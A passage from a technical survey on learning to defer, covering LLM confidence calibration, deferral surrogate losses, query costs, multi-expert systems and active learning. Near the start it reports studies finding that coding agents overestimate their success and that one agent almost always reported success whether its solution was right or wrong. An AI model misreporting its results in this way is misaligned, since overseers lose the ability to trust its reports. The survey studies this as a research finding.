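Designers can also ask a model how confident it is. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tried this on 2,100 decisions about whether school students had explained their mathematics correctly, passing low-confidence decisions to a larger model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857, GPT-5.4 nano 0.757 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.678. The Gemini model gave only three closely spaced confidence values, so no threshold could bring its results up to those of the larger model. The combined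 system with Haiku cost 76% less than Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 0.802 for agreement with human markers, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for Opus. However, Haiku alone had already scored 0.783.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or passed them to an expert, Qwen3-32B. An external rule that chose whichever answer had the higher expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. But the rule did no better using the model's confidence on each question than using its average accuracy. The gain came from comparing the model with the expert and the query cost.

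In a separate multiple-choice experiment, You and colleagues found that seven models asked more often when their confidence was lower, as they should. But they also asked on 21% to 94% of trials when the cost was so high that even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of their own. Better confidence scores would not fix this over-querying.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. The study inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to consult a human, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. If a model overestimates its accuracy by the same amount in every condition, the designer can raise the confidence threshold below which it asks for help by that amount. This wouldn't work for GPT-5-mini. Its estimated accuracy averaged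 80%, close to the true 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A higher threshold would catch more of the confident errors on comments but add needless queries on loans.

Agents are also overconfident on long coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and all three overestimated their success rates. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests one reason. An agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The software returned an error for a misspelled field name but not for a breach of company policy. Coding agents are trained on similar signals, such as whether tests pass and scripts run, and may come to treat code that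 runs as a finished task. An agent that asks only when it doubts its work would then ask about the misspelled field, which the software catches anyway, but not about the policy breach.

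## How deferral losses break when the expert has a price

A classifier that asks whenever its confidence is low ignores the expert, and it spends part of its training on cases the expert could have handled. The alternative is to train the classifier and the rejector together, as Mozannar and Sontag do with their surrogate loss. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) proposed a rival loss, the one-versus-all loss.

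Joint training helps most when the classifier is too simple to get everything right. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random problems with two groups of cases and an expert who did as well as possible on one group. The classifier and the rejector were both linear. Their loss did 6.4 percentage points better on average than a method that compares the classifier's confidence with the expert's, but only when they stopped training the classifier on examples the expert gets right. When those examples had half or full weight, the two methods did equally well.

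Both losses work well when queries are free. With a fixed cost per query, either can produce a classifier so poor that the whole system does worse than an ordinary classifier that never defers.

### The softmax loss

For a problem with *K* labels, Mozannar and Sontag's network produces *K* + 1 numbers for each image, one per label and one for "defer". The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Write *q*_k for the share of label *k* and *q*_defer for the share of "defer". The system defers if *q*_defer is the largest share, and otherwise chooses the label with the largest share. For a training image with correct label *y* and expert reading *m*, the loss with free queries is

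−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer

Each term shrinks towards zero as its share approaches 1. If the expert misreads the image, only the first term remains, which is the usual classification loss. If the expert is right, both terms apply, but they cannot both reach zero because the shares must add up to 1.

Averaged over many similar images, this loss is a weighted sum of −log terms, which is lowest when each share is proportional to its weight. The weight of label *k* is *p*_k, the probability that *k* is correct, and the weight of "defer" is *a*, the expert's accuracy on such images. The shares that minimize the loss are therefore *p*_k/(1 + *a*) for each label and *a*/(1 + *a*) for "defer". The loss is consistent because "defer" then has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label is, which is the optimal rule when queries are free.

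Suppose the most likely label is correct with probability 0.6 and the expert is correct with probability 0.9. The best share is 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 for "defer" and 0.6/1.9 = 0.316 for the top label, so the share for "defer" is larger by 0.158.

### The one-versus-all loss and the expert's accuracy

Comparing shares is enough when queries are free and all errors are equally serious. A designer who wants to weigh the benefit of a query against its cost, or scale that benefit by the stakes, needs the expert's actual accuracy. With the softmax loss, the designer has to calculate it from the defer share, as *q*_defer/(1 − *q*_defer). For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the correct share is 0.474. If the network outputs 0.494 instead, the estimated accuracy is 0.976, and the expert's apparent error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. The softmax function also allows shares above one half, which give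 an "accuracy" above 1. Verma and Nalisnick found that the softmax loss is not calibrated for the expert's correctness and does not guarantee valid probabilities.

Their one-versus-all loss keeps the same *K* + 1 outputs but treats each as a separate yes-or-no prediction. A sigmoid function turns each number into a value *v* between 0 and 1, without requiring the values to add up to anything. With free queries, the loss is

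−log v_y − Σ log(1 − v_k) − 1{m = y} · log v_defer − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − v_defer)

where the sum runs over all the wrong labels. The first two parts train the correct label's output towards 1 and the others towards 0. The last two train the defer output towards 1 when the expert is right and towards 0 when the expert is wrong. With unlimited data, each label's output becomes *p*_k and the defer output becomes *a*. In the example these are 0.6 and 0.9, and choosing the largest again gives the optimal rule.

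The drawback is that the label outputs no longer add up to 1, as probabilities should. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do badly when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others. Narasimhan and colleagues found that the label estimates can be poor when there are many labels.

### How a query cost smooths the labels

To include a query cost, Mozannar and Sontag assign each output a cost on each training example. The loss weights each output's −log term by the highest cost on that example minus the output's own cost. Narasimhan and colleagues simplify this by setting the highest cost to 1 + *c* for every example, where *c* is the query cost and an error costs 1.

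| Output | Cost | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0 | 1 + c |
| Each wrong label | 1 | c |
| "Defer", expert right | c | 1 |
| "Defer", expert wrong | 1 + c | 0 |

When *c* is zero, the wrong labels have no weight and the loss is the one given earlier. When *c* is positive, training pushes up the share of every wrong label as well as the correct one. Engineers call this label smoothing and sometimes use a little of it to discourage overconfidence, but here the amount is large. With 100 labels and a query cost of 0.1, the correct label has a weight of 1.1 and the 99 wrong labels have a combined weight of 9.9.

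A smaller constant alone would not work. With a constant of 1, "defer" would have a negative weight whenever the expert was wrong, and training could lower the loss without limit by driving the defer share towards zero.

The best shares are now

label k: (p_k + c) / (1 + Kc + a)  defer: a / (1 + Kc + a)

The loss is still consistent, because "defer" has the largest share exactly when *a* exceeds the top label's probability by more than *c*. But the denominator grows with the number of labels, so all the shares shrink. The table shows the same case as before, where the top label has probability 0.6 and the expert is right with probability 0.9.

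| Labels | Query cost | Share of "defer" | Share of top label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 0.474 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.310 | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

A query cost should reduce the margin somewhat, because it makes deferring less attractive. Here it lowers the expected saving from a query by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, but with 100 labels the margin falls by almost nine tenths. The difference would hardly affect an X-ray system that chooses between "normal" and "abnormal", but it would matter for one that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses.

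A margin of 0.017 is as good as one of 0.158 when data is unlimited. But when the training set is limited, the network's shares contain errors, and Narasimhan and colleagues point out that even small errors are then enough to swap the correct label with a competitor. They stress that this does not contradict the consistency proofs.

Mozannar and Sontag's own version smooths less. It uses the highest cost on each example, which is 1 when the expert is right and 1 + *c* when the expert is wrong, so it smooths only the examples that the expert gets wrong. In the case with 100 labels, the shares become 0.288 for "defer" and 0.217 for the top label, a margin of 0.071. The smoothing is much heavier where the expert is poor, and the classifier has to decide those cases itself. If the expert guesses at random among the 100 labels and the wrong labels are all equally likely, the top label's lead over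 each of them falls from 0.59 with free queries to 0.055 at a query cost of 0.1.

*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a general problem. Several consistent losses fit a single formula, and with any of them the gap between the correct label and its competitors shrinks in proportion to the number of labels unless the expert is perfect.

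Verma and Nalisnick's original loss did not include a fixed query cost. Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to include one, and their extension also gives each wrong label a positive weight of *c*. In the example, the best outputs are then 0.818 for "defer" and 0.636 for the top label, which are still well apart. Narasimhan and colleagues observed the same underfitting as with the softmax loss, so a narrow gap between the best outputs can't be the whole explanation. Each of the 99 wrong labels now has a target of about 0.09 instead of almost 0, and much of the training goes into fitting those targets. Liu and colleagues extended the loss differently, and their formula does bring the best outputs closer together, to 0.405 and 0.305.

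None of these works tests what happens when some errors cost more than others. Under Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, higher stakes should reduce the smoothing. If an error costs *s* and a query costs *c*, each wrong label has a weight of at most *c*, compared with *s* + *c* for the correct label. With *c* = 0.05, a wrong label's weight is at most about 5% of the correct label's on a routine case (*s* = 1) and 0.05% on a severe case (*s* = 100). This holds only if the designer takes the highest cost separately for each example. A single constant for all examples would have to be 100.05. On a routine case, the correct label would then have a weight of 100.05 and each wrong label 99.05, so the classifier would learn almost nothing from routine cases.

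### The damage to the classifier

Narasimhan and colleagues measured the underfitting on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier was a small image network, ResNet-8, and the expert was a larger network, ResNet-32, rather than a human. They varied the query cost from 0 to 1 and trained the classifier with the softmax loss at each value. They then recorded its accuracy on the training images and on new ones, along with the entropy of its label probabilities, which is highest when all labels have equal probability.

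As the query cost rose, accuracy on the training images fell substantially and entropy rose steadily. The fall in accuracy points to underfitting, because an overfitted classifier would have done well on its training images. The task does not justify the fall, since the most likely label for a photograph does not depend on what the expert charges. If anything, a higher query cost is a reason to want a better classifier, because the classifier will have to decide more cases itself.

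In other experiments, the expert was a specialist network that could recognize only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. When the query cost was high, systems trained with the softmax or one-versus-all loss were significantly less accurate than a classifier of the same kind that never deferred.

### Whether the damaged systems ask too little

There are reasons to expect these systems to defer too often in some cases and too rarely in others. The smoothing adds weight to every label and none to "defer", which might suggest that they rarely defer. The CIFAR-100 experiment can't confirm this, because its main results are the classifier's accuracy and entropy, not how often the system defers.

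One reason to expect too few queries is that random error in any of the many label scores can push it above the single score for "defer". With 100 labels and a query cost of 0.1, "defer" should have a share of 0.076 and each wrong label about 0.009. If training adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each share, the largest of the 99 wrong labels averages about 0.084 and beats "defer" more often than not. The system then chooses a wrong label instead of asking. With a query cost of zero, the same errors would be harmless because "defer" would start at 0.474.

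On the other hand, underfitting the classifier can favour deferring. Suppose a well-trained classifier would be 95% confident in a label. With an expert who is right 90% of the time and a query cost of 0.1, the system should keep the case. If underfitting lowers the classifier's confidence to 50%, deferring looks better. Underfitting may affect the rejector less, because predicting where the expert is reliable can be much simpler than telling 100 classes apart. The softmax loss can also overestimate the expert's accuracy, which favours deferring.

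Liu and colleagues report how often such systems defer. They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who gave the correct label 94% or 75% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. They compared each original loss with a repaired version that removes the smoothing. The table gives the percentage of images deferred, averaged over five runs.

| Expert's accuracy on known classes | Query cost | Softmax | Softmax, repaired | One-versus-all | One-versus-all, repaired |
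|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 11.1 |
| 94% | 0.2 | 17.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 8.4 |
| 94% | 0.3 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 6.8 |
| 94% | 0.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 10.2 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

The one-versus-all system deferred more than its repaired version in every row. With the 75% expert, it deferred more as the query cost rose, although a query cost is meant to discourage deferral. At a query cost of 0.4, each query to this expert adds at least 0.65 to the loss on average, because the expert also has a 25% chance of error. Deferring is therefore worthwhile only when the classifier is more than 65% likely to be wrong. The system still deferred on 22.3% of images, and those queries account for at least 14.5 points of its system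 loss of 49.5 per 100 images. The repaired system's total loss was 24.8.

The softmax results are mixed. The original loss led to slightly more deferral than the repaired one with the 94% expert, and to less with the 75% expert. Liu and colleagues also ran both versions on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with and without artificially varied training images. Across all tasks, the original softmax system deferred less than the repaired one in 11 of the 16 combinations of task and query cost.

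A system can defer less than the repaired system without under-querying, however, because the repaired system may itself ask too much. A better reference, though still not the optimal rule, is whichever of the study's six systems had the lowest system loss. The original softmax system deferred less than that system in only one of the 16 combinations, where their losses differed by 0.15 points. With the 75% expert and a cost of 0.4, for example, the best system used a third loss, also repaired, and deferred only 1.2% of images.

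The classifier was therefore what suffered most in these experiments. With the 94% expert, the original softmax system's loss rose from 22.2 per 100 images at a query cost of 0.1 to 35.3 at a cost of 0.4, while the repaired system's rose only from 20.6 to 24.4. Mozannar and Sontag's ordinary classifier, also a 28-layer network, had an error rate of 20.7% on CIFAR-100. The training conditions may have differed, but a system that never asked the expert would probably have beaten the original softmax system easily at the higher cost.

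When queries are free, a system trained with the softmax loss defers readily. Mozannar and Sontag tested such a system on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an expert simulated from the answers of crowdworkers who were right about 95% of the time. It deferred on 48% of images and got 96.3% right overall, while a method that compares confidence scores deferred on 21% and got 95.1% right. The additional queries would be worthwhile only if each cost less than about 4% as much as an error.

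One older loss did lead a system to stop asking entirely, for a different reason. Mozannar and Sontag adapted a loss from Madras and colleagues that divides responsibility for each case between the classifier and the expert, then weights their losses by those shares and adds them. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the others, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero during training while the expert's stayed the same, so training always favoured giving the classifier all the responsibility. On new images, an ordinary classifier of this kind was wrong about 10% of the time, including on classes where the expert made no mistakes. The system was clearly under-querying, even without a query cost.

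### Several experts and no query cost

A hospital with several radiologists also has to decide which one to ask. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended both losses to this problem by giving each expert a separate defer output. Each expert who gets a training example right adds another −log term to the softmax loss.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that this causes underfitting even when queries are free. The best share for label *k* is now

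p_k / (1 + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_J)

where *a*₁ to *a*_J are the accuracies of the *J* experts. Each expert increases the denominator, so adding experts flattens the label shares. Suppose again that the top label is correct with probability 0.6, and that there are 20 experts who are each right 90% of the time. The denominator is 19, and each expert's share exceeds the top label's by only 0.016. That is about the same margin as for one expert with 100 labels and a query cost of 0.1. Removing the label smoothing doesn't help, because there is none to remove.

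Adding experts should never make an optimal system worse, because the system can ignore them. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with simulated "dog experts". Each expert specialised in five breeds and gave the correct label on 85% or 88% of them (the paper gives both figures), on 75% of other dogs, and only by chance on everything else. No two experts shared a speciality, so each new one added some ability. The classifier was MobileNet-v2, a compact image network.

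| Number of experts | Softmax: error | Softmax: deferred | One-versus-all: error | One-versus-all: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7% | 10.9% | 45.8% | 11.6% |
| 8 | 44.2% | 11.3% | 52.6% | 13.3% |
| 12 | 46.4% | 11.5% | 57.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 47.0% | 11.6% | 62.2% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 66.6% | 16.1% |

The classifier's accuracy fell as the number of experts grew, and so did the system's. With a loss designed to avoid the problem, the error rate stayed between 41% and 43%. Dogs make up 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 12% of the images. With 20 experts, the one-versus-all system deferred on 16.1% of images, so it sent at least 4% of all images, none of them dogs, to an expert who could only guess. This is over-querying even when queries are free, unless the classifier was also guessing on those images.

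Adding experts does not always raise the deferral rate. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, where the experts' specialities overlapped, the softmax system deferred 35.5% of images with 4 experts and 30.7% with 20, while its error rate rose from 16.1% to 19.2%.

Liu and colleagues also used real annotators, on microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone. There were only three labels, so their number could not have caused much flattening. As the number of annotators rose from two to eight, the softmax system's deferral rate rose from 39% to 56%, and its error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%. Some increase in deferral is reasonable when there are more experts to choose from. The system with the improved loss also deferred more, with its rate rising from 31% to 39%, but its error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. With all eight annotators available, the softmax system's deferral rate was 17 percentage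 points higher than the improved system's, and it still made more mistakes.

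## Repairs to the training of deferral

A query cost harms the classifier only because it is part of the training loss. A designer can therefore leave the cost out until the classifier is trained, or include it in a form that smooths fewer labels. Other repairs address classifiers too simple to follow the optimal rule.

### Applying the query cost after training

In the simpler of two methods from Narasimhan and colleagues, called threshold correction, the designer trains a network as if queries were free and then applies the optimal rule to its estimates. The loss for each training image is

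−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log v − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − v)

where *p*_y is the network's probability for the correct label and *v* is its estimate of the probability that the expert is right. The label probabilities come from a softmax over the labels alone, so they add up to 1, and *v* comes from a separate sigmoid. The loss thus takes the better part of each of the two original losses.

After training, the system defers when

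1 − (largest label probability) > (1 − v) + c

Suppose the top label has probability 0.6 and the human's estimated chance of being right, *v*, is 0.9. At a query cost of 0.1, the system defers, because its own chance of error (0.4) is greater than the human's chance of error plus the query cost (0.2). At a query cost of 0.35, that sum rises to 0.45, so the system keeps the case. The designer can change the cost without retraining, since the estimates don't depend on it.

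The earlier bound on excess loss applies to this method. If the average errors are 0.04 for the label probabilities and 0.01 for the expert's estimated error rate, the system loses at most 0.064 more per case than the optimal rule at a query cost of 0.1, and at most 0.076 more at a cost of 0.4. A higher query cost therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly. The guarantee is still loose, since 0.064 amounts to more than six errors per 100 cases.

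The other method freezes the classifier and trains only a rejector. If *v* now stands for the rejector's output between 0 and 1, the loss is

−1{classifier wrong} · log v − (1{expert wrong} + c) · log(1 − v)

With unlimited data, the output becomes *e*_m / (*e*_m + *e*_h + *c*). The system defers when this exceeds one half, which is the optimal rule for that classifier. For the hard images in the invented hospital, the output is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.79, so the system defers. For the easy images it is 0.4, so the system classifies them itself. The designer can include stakes by multiplying both error terms by *s* and leaving *c* unchanged.

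This method has to learn only whether asking is worthwhile, which may be easier than estimating two error rates. But the designer must retrain the rejector whenever the query cost changes, and needs suitable data to do so. A large network may classify almost all its training images correctly, so a rejector trained on the same images would see almost no classifier errors and learn to ask too seldom. Training the rejector on images the classifier has never seen avoids this problem.

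Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods with specialist expert networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both did better than the original losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few images, and threshold correction did slightly better than training a rejector. On an artificial problem with a linear classifier, training a rejector worked better because a linear model could not estimate the label probabilities reliably.

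When the expert was a larger network trained on every class, the two methods still did much better than the original losses at low deferral rates, but they only matched or slightly beat a plain confidence threshold. Modelling the expert matters most when the expert is good at some cases and bad at others.

Both methods also depend on the classifier they start from, and any weakness in it carries over to the finished system.

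### Smoothing only the top label

Liu and colleagues wanted a loss that trains everything at once and includes the query cost, without flattening the label probabilities. They noticed that the optimal rule for deferring only requires comparing the expert with the most likely label, but the original losses add weight to every label so that each one compares correctly with "defer".

Their 2024 loss adds the weight to a single label. Nobody knows in advance which label is most likely, so the loss uses whichever one the network currently ranks highest. In softmax form, it is

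−log q_y − (1 − c) · 1{m = y} · log q_defer − c · 1{m ≠ y} · log q_top

where *q*_top is the largest share among the labels. In the earlier case with 100 labels and a query cost of 0.1, the best shares are 0.445 for "defer" and 0.335 for the top label. The margin is 0.110, compared with 0.071 under Mozannar and Sontag's version, and it stays at 0.110 however many labels there are. The change is larger where the expert only guesses. There the top label's lead over each competitor rises from 0.055 to 0.63.

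Relying on the network's own ranking could be circular, because early in training the top label is often wrong and the loss then reinforces it. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is still consistent, since it can reach its lowest value only when the top label is the most likely one. But training might settle at a higher value, which the proof does not cover.

In the experiments, the gain from the repair grew with the query cost. On CIFAR-100 with the 94% expert and a cost of 0.4, the repair halved the one-versus-all system's loss, from 50.7 to 25.2 per 100 images. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, the same change reduced the loss from 13.7 to 12.3. At a cost of 0.1, there was sometimes no gain. For example, on CIFAR-10 without artificially varied training images, the softmax system's loss stayed at 21.1 after the repair.

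A repaired loss may still lead to too few queries. In that last setting, Liu and colleagues also repaired a system trained with an asymmetric softmax, a variant meant to estimate the expert's accuracy better. It deferred 2.7% of images and had a loss of 23.3, while the repaired softmax system deferred 19.7% and had a loss of 21.1. Differences between the classifiers could also explain the higher loss, because the repaired one-versus-all system deferred only 5.2% and had the lowest loss of all, 20.8.

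### Training with several experts

With several experts, the labels flatten because each expert who gets an image right adds a term to the loss. The 2024 repair keeps only the top label. Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that similarly keeping only the term for the expert the network currently ranks highest fails, because the resulting loss is discontinuous.

Suppose Anna reads a training image correctly and Ben misreads it, and the network gives each of them a share of about 0.2. If Anna's share is slightly larger, the loss includes −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If Ben's is slightly larger, the top expert is wrong and that term disappears. The loss is therefore lower when the network ranks the wrong expert first, and a tiny change in the network can make the loss jump by about 1.6, which training in small steps can't handle.

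Their solution, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), first discards the experts who got the training image wrong, then keeps the term for the highest-ranked expert among the rest. If nobody was right, there is no expert term. When the top position passes from one correct expert to another, their shares are equal at that moment, so the loss doesn't jump. The best share for label *k* becomes

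p_k / (1 + probability that at least one expert is right)

The denominator can't exceed 2, whereas it was 19 in the earlier example with 20 experts. A label with probability 0.6 therefore gets a share of at least 0.3 instead of 0.032.

Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent if the best expert is unique and always adds more than any other expert to the chance that someone in a group is right. They expect this condition to be common in practice, and it is sufficient but not necessary. The condition can fail when a generalist works alongside specialists. Suppose a system cannot tell 100 images apart. Three specialists are each right on a different 33 of them, and a generalist is right on 51, spread evenly over the specialists' 99. Under the softmax version of PiCCE, the loss is lowest when the specialists get equal shares and the generalist gets none, because the three together already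 cover everything the generalist gets right. If the classifier is right on 40% of these images, the system keeps them all, since 40% is better than any specialist's 33%, when it should have asked the generalist, who is right on 51%. The system under-queries here even though queries are free and data are unlimited.

PiCCE, the improved loss from the experiments with dog experts and bone images described earlier, also helped on Chaoyang, another dataset with real human annotators. With eight annotators, it reduced the softmax system's error rate from 3.4% to 2.0%, while deferrals fell from 59% to 49%.

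None of these experiments included a query cost. When the consistency condition holds, the one-versus-all version of PiCCE estimates the best expert's accuracy, so a designer could add a cost afterwards, as in threshold correction. For each of the other experts, it estimates only how often that expert is right when everyone ranked higher is wrong. If a junior radiologist costs much less than a senior one and is almost as good, these estimates won't show that the junior is the better choice.

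A hospital may also have to choose what advice to send a radiologist with an image, such as the patient's earlier scans. Suppose an error adds 1 to the loss and fetching the scans adds 0.03. Anna misreads 10% of images without the scans and 9% with them, while Ben misreads 14% without them and 2% with them. Anna's expected loss is then 0.10 without the scans and 0.12 with them, and Ben's is 0.14 without them and 0.05 with them. If one output picks the radiologist based on results without scans, and another then decides whether that radiologist needs them, the system chooses Anna without scans, at twice the loss of the best option. More data would not correct this, so separate outputs trained this way are inconsistent. The remedy is to give each combination of expert and advice its own output and choose among all of them at once.

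### When the model is too simple

Consistency guarantees the optimal rule only if the model can take any form. A hospital with few images might have to use a linear classifier and a linear rejector, and training with a consistent loss may then fail to find a good pair even when one exists. The hardness result of Mozannar and colleagues, described earlier, rules out an efficient method that always succeeds. Its proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only when the rejector keeps the case and the classifier outputs "yes", so training it means finding two half-spaces whose overlap contains exactly the positive cases, a problem already known to be hard.

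A designer can still solve moderately sized problems exactly. Mozannar and colleagues write the task as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case, one variable records whether the classifier is wrong and another whether the rejector defers. Standard software then searches for the classifier and rejector that together make the fewest errors. The designer can cap the share of deferred cases by adding one constraint, but the program takes too long to run on large datasets.

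For larger problems, they designed a surrogate with a property called realizable consistency. If some model of the permitted form has zero system loss, minimising the surrogate over models of that form finds one. The permitted models must allow the designer to multiply all their scores by any number, as linear models and common neural networks do. The loss is

−2 log(q_y + q_defer) if the expert is right, and −2 log q_y if the expert is wrong

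When the expert is right, the outcome is the same whether the network predicts the correct label or defers. If the network gives "defer" a share of 0.99 and the correct label 0.005, the original softmax loss is 5.3 and the new loss is 0.01. Almost all of the original loss penalizes the network for failing to predict a label that the system doesn't need. The new loss therefore lets a simple classifier concentrate on the cases it won't defer.

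On the artificial problem where the earlier methods had failed, this loss and the exact method both made almost no errors. On noisier data with 1,000 training cases, the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real datasets, the new loss only matched the best earlier methods.

The drawback is that the classifier may be poor on the cases it hands over. This matters if the radiologist is away, or if the query cost rises and the system should classify more cases itself. Mozannar and colleagues let the designer mix in some ordinary classification loss, which trains the classifier on every case but gives up the guarantee.

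They left open whether their loss was also consistent in the usual sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in 2024 that it is when queries are free, and placed it in a larger family of losses. Only one member of that family has a proof for general deferral costs. Write *C* for the whole cost of deferring a case, including any mistake by the expert, with a classifier error costing 1. The loss then simplifies to

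1 − q_y − (1 − C) · q_defer

This equals the expected system loss when the system picks its action at random, with the shares as probabilities. The best solution puts the whole share on the option with the lowest expected loss, however many labels there are, so the query cost doesn't make the shares more even.

When the correct label's share is 0.01, as it might be at the start of training with 100 labels, the loss is about 100 times less steep than the usual −log term, so training may be slow. The guarantee also weakens as the number of labels, *K*, grows, because the excess system loss can be up to *K* + 1 times the excess surrogate loss. The proof requires *C* to be at most 1, but an expert's mistake plus a query cost comes to more than 1. Dividing *C* by 1 + *c* meets this requirement but slightly understates the loss from asking.

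Realizable consistency is of little use when every query adds to the loss. A system can then have zero loss only if it never asks and never makes a mistake, so the guarantee covers only problems that the classifier can solve alone. Ordinary consistency under general costs is more useful for a system that needs an expert and is penalized for consulting one.

The experiments with these losses treated queries as free, which hides large differences in how often the systems ask. On CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels, the newer loss above gave 96.6% accuracy with 23% of images deferred, compared with 96.3% and 36% for Mozannar and Sontag's loss, so it would also lower query costs in this case.

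The extension to several experts had the opposite effect. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) tested it on SVHN, a standard image dataset, with two simulated experts who each knew 30% of the classes. The extended method deferred 73% of images and was 96.1% accurate, compared with 21% and 95.8% for an earlier loss. The extra queries would be worthwhile only if each cost less than about 0.6% of the cost of an error. Including a query cost in training might reduce deferral, but the experiments did not include one.

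Mao and colleagues also studied systems whose classifier is already fixed. With one human expert, their loss has the same form as Narasimhan and colleagues' rejector loss, and they prove it is realizable-consistent as well. With more experts, their proof assumes that at most one of them, counting the classifier, is right on any case. Radiologists who agree on most X-rays would violate this assumption. In experiments, their method improved on an earlier one by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

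### Wrong costs and wrong stakes

These repairs are all meant to produce the optimal rule for the query cost and stakes that the designer supplies. In the earlier example with 990 routine and 10 severe cases, a system that counts every error equally never asks for help, and it still wouldn't after a perfect repair. The training data can't be used to detect this mistake, because they contain correct labels and expert readings but no measure of the harm done by a missed pneumonia.

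The repairs differ in how easily a designer can fix such a mistake. With threshold correction, the designer puts the new values of *s* and *c* into the rule and keeps the network. With a frozen classifier, the designer retrains only the rejector. If the loss included the query cost from the start, the designer has to retrain the whole system.

Even with a corrected threshold, a change in stakes may expose poor estimates of error rates. The severe cases made up only 1% of the training data, so a network can estimate their error rates badly and still have a small average error.

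## Learning when every label or reward must be bought

A network that estimates its error rates badly on severe cases needs more labelled examples of them, and each label takes up an expert's time. These labels mainly improve later decisions, so their value depends on how many such decisions there will be. In the earlier example, a hospital's model misreads 30% of children's X-rays, an error costs 1 and a query costs 0.05. Suppose that labelling 500 more of these X-rays would cut the error rate to 10%. The labels would cost 25 in total and save 0.2 on each later X-ray of a child, so they are worth buying only if the hospital expects more than 125 such X-rays.

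### Choosing which labels to buy

Active learning is meant to spend a limited budget on the most informative labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes its two main forms. In pool-based active learning, the system picks a batch of examples from a stored collection, buys their labels, retrains, and repeats until it is accurate enough. In online active learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the system decides whether to buy a label for each.

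Many methods treat an example as informative if the model is unsure about it. In the hospital, they would spend the budget on the hazy adult images, which the model reads with 80% confidence. They would buy almost no labels for the children's images, which the model reads with 99.5% confidence but often gets wrong.

Ji and colleagues used active learning to train a language model with fewer human judgements. Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these choices. The active version, ADPO, requests a human judgement only when the model's uncertainty about the choice is above a threshold, and otherwise trains the model on its own prediction. ADPO used about half as many judgements as DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard benchmarks.

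Ji and colleagues also analysed a simpler algorithm that chooses between answers described by *d* features. If the best answer to any prompt beats every worse one by at least Δ, the algorithm makes at most about *d*²/Δ² queries, however long it runs. This algorithm updates its policy only when it asks for a label, whereas ADPO also learns from its own unchecked predictions. A confident mistake can then become training data, and the theory does not cover that risk.

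Training a deferral system also requires many queries, because the usual losses need every expert's reading of every training image. With 10,000 images and four experts, that means 40,000 readings. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this number for systems whose classifier is already fixed. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for choosing an expert and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. For each image, it then takes these steps:

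1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It calculates how much the remaining candidates disagree about that expert on this image, as a number between 0 and 1.
3. It asks the expert with that probability, so it never asks if all the candidates agree.
4. It gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by the probability of having asked for it.

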